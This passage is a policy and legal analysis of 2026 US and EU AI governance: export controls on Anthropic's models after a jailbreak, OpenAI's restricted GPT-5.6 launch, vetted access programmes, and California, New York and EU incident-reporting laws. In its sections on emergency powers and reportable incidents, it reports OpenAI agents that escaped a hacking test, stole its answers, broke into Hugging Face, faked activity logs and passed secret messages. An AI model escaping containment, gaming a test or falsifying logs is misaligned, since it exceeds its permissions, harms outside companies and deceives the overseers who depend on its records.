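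Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can use distillation to copy some of the model's skills, so access gives away part of the technology. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. However, distillation takes an enormous number of questions, and someone who asks Fable 5 to edit a letter learns almost nothing about how it works. This argument would support limits on bulk use or on suspicious customers much better than a ban on every foreign user.

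BIS rejected alternatives that might have been easier to defend. It could have controlled only the weights, or named particular kinds of dangerous output. Neither would have stopped most foreigners from using Fable 5 for ordinary work. It could also have added AI models to the general list of controlled items, as the Biden administration had done with some model weights in its "AI Diffusion Rule". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, saying it would have stifled innovation.

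Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, before the letter was public. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The second assessment is more credible because the published text fits poorly with the rule it cited.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, sued the government. Its developers in Canada could not work with the models under the order. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The shutdown also cut off AISI, which was in the middle of testing the models.

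On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed unavailable for longer. This order makes sense if officials worried most about unknown users, since Mythos 5 customers had already gone through a selection process.

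Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurements, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The new filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming.

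In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce kept the right to demand a licence again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. The law firm, which represented Legion, criticizes the letter for setting no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offering no hearing or appeal. Its clients had an interest in the dispute, but the criticism is fair, because other developers still cannot tell what kind of jailbreak would lead to the same order.

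Legion dropped its suit after access returned, so the court never ruled on the order.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. It showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance, and officials asked for a smaller start. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies instead. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government approved these companies' participation, but OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with officials.

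The preview covered three versions, of which Sol was the most powerful. Another, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, so holding Terra back probably prevented little extra harm, unless Terra was unusually good at hacking for a model of its general ability. A request limited to Sol would have provided most of the same protection.

OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). But its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said that reviews like this were not sustainable. OpenAI expected to add more companies within a week and to launch broadly soon after. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the broad launch.

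No public document shows that officials threatened OpenAI, or what they would have done if it had refused. Officials could have sent another export control letter, with the same legal weaknesses as the first. On the day OpenAI launched its preview, it would also have known that Anthropic's most advanced public model was still offline.

### The dispute over de facto licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system. He accepts that no single step amounts to one. But officials took one company's models off the market, limited another company's launch, and then cleared that launch, while refusing to publish their rules. Conner thinks the export controls worked as a threat to every other developer. He also worries that a president could secretly demand changes in what a model says about politics as a condition of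 releasing it.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, came to a similar view from the political right. He had predicted in early June that the voluntary programme would become compulsory in practice. After the action against Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6, he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved.

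The administration responds that its review is voluntary and that the June order does not authorise licensing. Officials presented the action against Anthropic as a response to a specific danger, taken only after the company would not cooperate. An official told Mitchell that Trump did not want to hurt the industry. On this view, the controls were an emergency measure that ended within three weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a reasonable request.

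The restriction on Anthropic was a literal licensing requirement. From 12 to 30 June, the company needed government permission to provide its models to foreigners, and the letter included instructions for applying. The administration correctly says that this requirement came from export control law and not from the June order, but the effect on Anthropic's customers was the same.

The GPT-5.6 case is harder to judge because OpenAI's agreement alone does not prove that it felt threatened. OpenAI may have cooperated for its own reasons, since it had worked with government testers for years and wanted Congress to make evaluations mandatory. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that large developers can also gain from an informal arrangement that lets them influence the rules. But Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request to pause and received a legal order the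 same day, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would be risky.

The term "licensing system" may make the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. A drug company applying to the FDA knows roughly what trials it must run, gets a formal decision and can challenge a refusal. OpenAI had none of these protections in June. The August framework, which is still secret, might have provided some of them.

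Defenders of the administration could reasonably argue that two cases in one month don't establish a permanent system. The best evidence against Conner and Ball would be a developer that openly declined a request to delay a powerful model and suffered no consequences, but there is no such case on the public record.

### The case for a fast emergency power

Many critics of the June order still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power with access to the courts. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations, but that the decision on Anthropic lacked a clear, rules-based process.

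The main argument for such a power is speed. An ordinary regulation usually takes months to write, while a working jailbreak can spread online in hours. A model may also act without any human attacker. Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) cites the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face and roamed the internet for four days. An emergency shutdown would not have prevented the initial break-in, but it might have ended it sooner. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, is one of the House members who questioned Lutnick's order, so he evidently wants both a shutdown power and limits on it. Bills to create a shutdown power are before Congress.

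The Atlantic Council proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend a model, and send that finding to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. CAISI would assess the danger, and BIS could enforce only restrictions based on CAISI's written finding.

These rules would have changed the June case, though not in every way the Atlantic Council suggests. The order lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have affected it. Requiring a written finding would have mattered much more, because officials would have had to explain what harm was happening, and Amazon's report apparently described none. Officials might have waited, or asked CAISI to test the jailbreak over the weekend.

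But a requirement of *ongoing* harm is probably too strict for the worst dangers. If a model started giving reliable instructions for a biological weapon, officials should not have to wait until somebody used them. A better standard would allow action when there is strong evidence that serious harm is likely soon, and require a prompt review afterwards. The government would still have found this standard hard to meet in June, since weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report.

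Any emergency power also affects what companies will tell the government. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can lead to an order against them. Outside researchers might also withhold what they find. For example, a company that finds a flaw in a partner's model might not report it if doing so could take the model away from all its own customers. Criteria that distinguish a minor jailbreak from an emergency would reduce this fear. After the shutdown, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft began drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on at least the first measure.

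### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a rule that stops people from communicating until the government allows it. To apply this to AI, courts must first decide who is speaking. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably protect a model's algorithms, because people can read and learn from them, but not its weights. They also expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to write, although the model itself would have no speech rights.

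The closest precedent also involved export controls. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated the program as a weapon and said he needed a licence. A federal district court agreed with Bernstein that software can be speech, but the litigation never produced a binding national rule.

Anthropic looks less like a publisher than Bernstein, who wanted other people to read his code, because it was selling a service and keeping its model secret. Its customers may have a better argument, because a person who uses Fable 5 to write an article loses a tool for speaking. The government could reply that customers can still write with hundreds of other tools, and that it acted because of a hacking risk, not an opinion. That would be a good defence unless a court found that officials really wanted to punish Anthropic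 for its views. Hegseth's comments could be important evidence of that motive.

Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing scheme for model releases could survive even if the First Amendment applies, as long as it has proper procedures. Courts have accepted some permit systems. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Lutnick's letter set no deadline for a decision and provided no route to a court. If a judge decided that access to a model is protected speech, the letter would be much harder to defend than a licensing law that Congress had written for this situation.

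A restriction on research would face a stricter test. If the government stopped a scientist from publishing a new training method, it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A vague fear that the method might someday lead to a more dangerous model would not be enough.

### Major questions

Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts will not assume that Congress gave an agency a power of vast economic or political importance unless the law clearly says so. The doctrine is meant to stop officials from finding sweeping new powers in old or vague statutes. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which he had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Rozenshtein thinks the doctrine would also hinder ambitious uses of the Defense Production Act.

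The June order seems vulnerable to the same objection. Officials used a law about exports to take a product away from people who were not exporting anything, including Americans. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not clearly cover such use. The vote would not decide the question in court, because one chamber cannot change the law alone and some members may only have wanted to remove doubt about what the law already covered.

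The government can reasonably point out that Congress wrote the 2018 act specifically to protect national security and has long accepted that BIS can regulate deemed exports. The letter also covered only two models, not the whole industry, and judges often defer to the executive on foreign threats. These points would be most persuasive if BIS had stopped Anthropic from sending weights to China. They do much less to justify a rule requiring every American developer to get approval before releasing a model at home. Mark and Scher think such a rule would need a new law.

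Courts may not decide these questions soon, because a developer that fights an order risks penalties, bad relations with a regulator and months without its product. Anthropic negotiated and had both models back in less than three weeks. Another company in its position might also negotiate, even if it strongly objected to the government's reading of the law.

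## Choosing who may use a restricted capability

In June 2026, the Commerce Department let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations. Limiting a dangerous capability to vetted users is the usual alternative to a full ban. Anthropic and OpenAI now run programmes that do this for hacking and biology. The companies do most of the vetting, and the US government takes part in some of the most sensitive decisions.

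### From application to revocation

Vetting starts with checking who the applicant is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the hacking safeguards on some Claude models. Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also requires individuals in its programme, Daybreak, to have a physical security key, which makes an approved account much harder to steal but doesn't show that its owner is honest.

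Applicants then have to show a legitimate purpose, which is harder to check than their identity. For basic access, Anthropic asks them to describe their security work. A company that breaks into clients' systems with permission needs better evidence, such as a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller company without such a credit can qualify if it has at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and proof of recent work. This evidence shows what applicants have done, but they could still misuse the model later.

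The company then sets the level of access. Anthropic has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
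| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

OpenAI has two access tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for offensive testing. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only to Red users, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the outer filters, but the model itself still refuses, so a criminal who got Blue by fraud would gain little help with such requests. Most of the extra danger is in Red, and OpenAI now accepts applications for it only from organisations.

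Once users have access, the company needs to see what they do with it. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly because some attacks are visible only across many requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may limit its more permissive models where it cannot store data or see who is asking. Some honest customers will dislike this monitoring because their requests may describe unfixed flaws in their own systems.

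Finally, the company can revoke access. This stops further misuse, but the user keeps any exploit the model has already written. Companies also remove the wrong people. In August, OpenAI apologised for a fault in its verification process that cut off some individual Blue users. It invited some of them to reapply, but people who failed a check at that time had no right to retry or appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

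### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the partners in Project Glasswing. In its May update, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, and people checked some of the results. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security companies, examined 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. If the same share holds for the rest, the search found about

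6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870 serious flaws.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained about the lack of repairs and said Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic had already answered part of this complaint by explaining that it gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. Keeping unfixed flaws secret is also normal practice. But Schneier is right that outsiders could not check the partners' total, and defenders gain little from getting access first if they spend that time waiting for repairs.

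Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the project was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The selection favours large suppliers, which makes sense because one repair by a supplier protects all its customers.

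OpenAI was more critical of hand-picking users. In April, it said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that a company should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and should rely on objective checks that it can automate. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals, while OpenAI requires separate approval for its more advanced hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, even from organisations that already have Red.

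### Fable and access for biologists

A developer can also restrict certain requests instead of certain people. Anyone can use Fable 5, but when its filters detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tells users when this happens and reported at launch that the switch affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Because most people never ask about viruses, that average could be far below the rate for specialists. A virologist might get the weaker model in nearly every session, since Anthropic set the filters to catch most biology and chemistry requests.

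Anthropic had a reason to set them so broadly. In one test, its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus is used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Biologists therefore waited longer than security professionals for the strongest models. In August, Anthropic still limited biologists to Opus. It had just enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme it was setting up with the US government. By November, biomedical organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

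OpenAI built a separate life-sciences model and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another scheme, which gives selected institutions less restricted services after the company has considered their biosafety and security controls. Vetting institutions is sensible because a university can supervise its researchers in a way that an AI company cannot, but it leaves out competent biologists who work alone.

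### Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities

In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would help public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Federal Register text names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which often have few security staff. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* objects that the order does not specify who will provide the tools or which budget will pay for them.

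Companies have filled some of the gap. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services in the United States and abroad. Part of this is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so the commitment probably costs the company less than $1 billion.

A hospital with two IT workers may have no use for a model that writes exploits, even at a discount. It needs someone to find the flaws in its systems and help fix them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) proposes providing this help through products that hospitals and utilities already use. The supplier's software runs Mythos 5 in the background, and the hospital gets a suggested fix or an alert but cannot ask the model for anything else. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber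 models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike. This is probably the most realistic way to reach small organisations, although they still have to install the fixes.

Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. A rural hospital could benefit from this without using a frontier model. But heise online points out that the order does not require officials to disclose the flaws publicly. The NSA, which helps run the clearinghouse, also hacks foreign computers, so it could have a reason to delay some fixes.

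### Nationality, employer, purpose and security

Every rule for choosing users keeps out some people who would do no harm and lets in some who would.

| Rule | Example | Wrongly keeps out | Wrongly lets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | The June 2026 order | A Canadian engineer at an American security company | An American criminal |
| Employer | Project Glasswing | A skilled researcher who works alone | A dishonest employee of an approved company |
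| Purpose | Proof of past security testing | A new company with no record | An applicant who lies about future plans |
| Security standard | Managed devices and background checks | A small utility with old equipment | A foreign intelligence service with a front company |

Restricting access by nationality is the crudest of these rules. It could stop some foreign spies from using a model, but a spy can use a front company or a stolen American account. It would also exclude allies such as Ukraine. In September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's cyber response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals.

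A user's purpose is the criterion closest to what governments care about, but it is also the easiest to lie about. Security standards address a different problem, that someone may steal an honest user's access. Anthropic therefore combines several rules in its higher tiers. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must show that its organisation has a real security programme, confirm that someone authorises each test in advance, and have background checks and company-controlled devices.

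Adding checks has diminishing returns. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 50 are attackers, and a check rejects 90% of attackers and 5% of honest applicants. It keeps out 45 attackers and about 498 honest people, or 11 honest people for each attacker. A second, independent check with the same rejection rates would catch 4.5 of the remaining five attackers on average, but would also reject about 473 more honest people, or 105 for each extra attacker. The second check may be worthwhile for a model that can attack power grids, but probably not for one that helps analyse malware.

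### What security firms lost in June 2026

The export control order suddenly cut off approved users' access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, who said that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She warned that they had limited time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar models. She also said that a rule against foreign nationals would split up security teams and push people towards less visible workarounds. Executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to Lutnick to complain that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

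The loss is hard to measure because nobody knows which flaws the firms would have found. Approved organisations could get Mythos 5 back after two weeks. Epoch AI's central estimate was that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. If Mythos gave defenders a head start of that length, two weeks was about 7% of it. That is a real loss but not a disaster, especially since firms could still use older models.

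Safeguards also hinder defenders when no government is involved. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates across frontier models.

### Screening synthetic DNA

Some controls work regardless of which model an attacker uses. Against hacking, these include installing security updates quickly and requiring a second proof of identity at login. In biology, the main one is screening synthetic DNA orders.

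Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. A careful seller checks who the customer is and compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If part of an order matches a dangerous virus, the seller can ask what the DNA is for and refuse to make it. This also protects against people who use open-weight models. But a buyer might split an order between several sellers, find one that does not screen, or make the DNA with a laboratory machine. AI could also help design a harmful sequence that does not closely resemble any the seller checks for.

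The federal government has tried to require screening through research funding, as Biden's 2023 order proposed. The White House science office issued a framework for this in 2024. In May 2025, Trump ordered the office to revise or replace it within 90 days and to add ways of enforcing it, but the deadline passed without a new framework. His July 2025 AI Action Plan also called for a way for sellers to share information about suspicious customers. None of these measures legally requires every seller to screen, so a privately funded buyer can still choose one that does not. Requiring all sellers to screen would probably take an act of Congress.

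### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, rather than to a model, and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

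Withholding the methods is easier to justify here than for an ordinary software flaw. A programmer usually needs to know where a flaw is to repair it, but an organisation can switch to the newer encryption without knowing how to break the old kind. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models to make it harder for users to get help with similar attacks.

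However, the secrecy caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. On 2 December, the NSA urged organisations to replace their encryption sooner, partly because of what AI companies had told it in private. The same day, it joined CISA and the White House cyber office in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged. Outsiders still could not tell which systems to replace first, because the companies had not said which cryptography was weak.

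Telling one government first also gives that government an advantage. American intelligence agencies could use the weaknesses to read foreign messages before other countries have upgraded, although there is no public evidence that they have done so. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States also do this research, so someone else may find the same weaknesses and handle them less carefully.

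## Duties that statutes put on developers

California and the European Union require developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, assess the risk of catastrophic misuse and report some incidents. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. All three let a developer release a model without first getting permission, but China makes companies register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. By early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission had announced a penalty under these rules.

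### The laws and their dates

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A year before signing it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

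New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments she signed in March 2026, which brought the act close to California's law. Large parts of the two texts are now identical.

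The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. A Code of Practice explains one way to comply, and its safety and security chapter is for developers of models that pose "systemic risk". Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

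| Law | In force | Who receives incident reports | Deadline for an incident report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
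| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the act; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In both states, the 24-hour report goes to whichever police or public safety agency is appropriate.

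Illinois has enacted a third state law, SB 315, which requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says no other American jurisdiction imposes this duty.

### Safety frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risk from models it runs internally.

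The law lets each company decide what to commit to. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to say whether and how they manage these risks. For example, a company could comply by promising to hold back any model that could guide a novice through growing a virus, or by promising to act only if the model could design a complete weapon.

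A large developer that breaks its published framework breaks the law. It can weaken the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Making the framework binding gives companies a reason to promise little, because a company that commits to strict testing takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids.

New York requires slightly more than California. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York's new office can also write rules, so it may be able to reject a vague framework more easily than California can.

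The EU code is stricter. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory sets its own limit on acceptable risk in advance and may not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. It must also send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, so officials can read its reasoning and challenge it.

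*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's lighter approach, arguing that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that a detailed rule could soon be out of date. California therefore lets companies design their own practices and gathers evidence for later rules. That is reasonable if officials can check what the companies tell them, but SB 53 gives them few ways to do so.

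### Risk assessments for weapons and hacking

When a large developer releases a new frontier model in California, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but where it can safely do so, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

The assessments concern "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

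- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition, which New York copied, covers helping a person make a biological weapon but not helping a person write malware, however much damage the malware does. It covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The legislature may have wanted to avoid covering ordinary programming help, but as a result SB 53 mostly does not cover help for human hackers, the main subject of the federal order.

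The statute also excludes information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form outside a foundation model. Uplift trials make a similar comparison with internet search. Older AI models do not count as outside sources, so the exclusion would not support the argument Anthropic made about Fable 5 in June, that competing models would have given the same help.

California and New York also require large developers to send officials summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish these assessments, which no major developer was doing at the time.

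Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company must report its assessments but the law sets no minimum for them, the company has an incentive to make fewer or weaker ones. SB 53 limits that incentive somewhat by requiring the company to explain in its framework how it assesses internal risks, and then to do what it wrote.

### Security of model weights

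Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders or staff. The law does not require any particular protection, such as special hardware or a limit on how many employees have access.

The EU act requires "adequate" security for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The code requires each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including at least outside criminals and disloyal insiders. The code does not require protection against a foreign intelligence service, which would be far more expensive.

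California requires a company to report stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied a model that was very good at designing pathogens, the developer could probably stay silent until somebody got hurt. Arnold and Llerena would make companies report the theft of a model even when it has caused no harm. Their proposal is sensible, since officials can do more about a stolen model before somebody uses it.

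### What counts as a reportable incident

The California, New York and Illinois laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. The term covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either hurts someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

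The first serious case under the definition came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was injured and the known financial damage was small, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena considered each part of that clause. The models had arguably deceived OpenAI by stealing the answers to its test, which was meant to measure hacking but not to provoke an attack on a real company. A materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest part to show, so they concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

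California agreed. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". About 700 agents joined the attack. According to Mission Local, a later report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left each other secret messages. Falsified logs are much better evidence of deception than anything public in July, so the state has good reason to reconsider the question.

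A report would have contained little anyway, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena would want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. The Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to demand those details.

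The EU AI Act has a similar problem because its reporting duty applies to a "serious incident", which it defines by the harm that results: death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for interpreting the duty according to its purpose, so that regulators hear about more events. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

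Without a high threshold, a small office could receive more reports of failed jailbreaks than it can handle. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But a four-item form takes a company very little effort, so California could require many more reports before the burden became serious.

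### Whistleblowers

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities or their managers. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such warnings, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to its directors every quarter.

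If the employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a difficult standard to meet, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer in a data centre who notices someone copying weights might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing the group. "Illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, under which other employees can still report violations. But they cannot use SB 53's special channel, and its definition excludes contractors altogether.

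The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies this as one of the main differences between the two laws. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees.

### Penalties

The state fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in annual revenue. The largest possible EU fine would be

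0.03 × $10 billion = $300 million,

which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A California fine of $1 million would be 0.01% of the company's revenue. It would probably worry the company less than the publicity or the lawsuits that might follow.

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, has the same limit.

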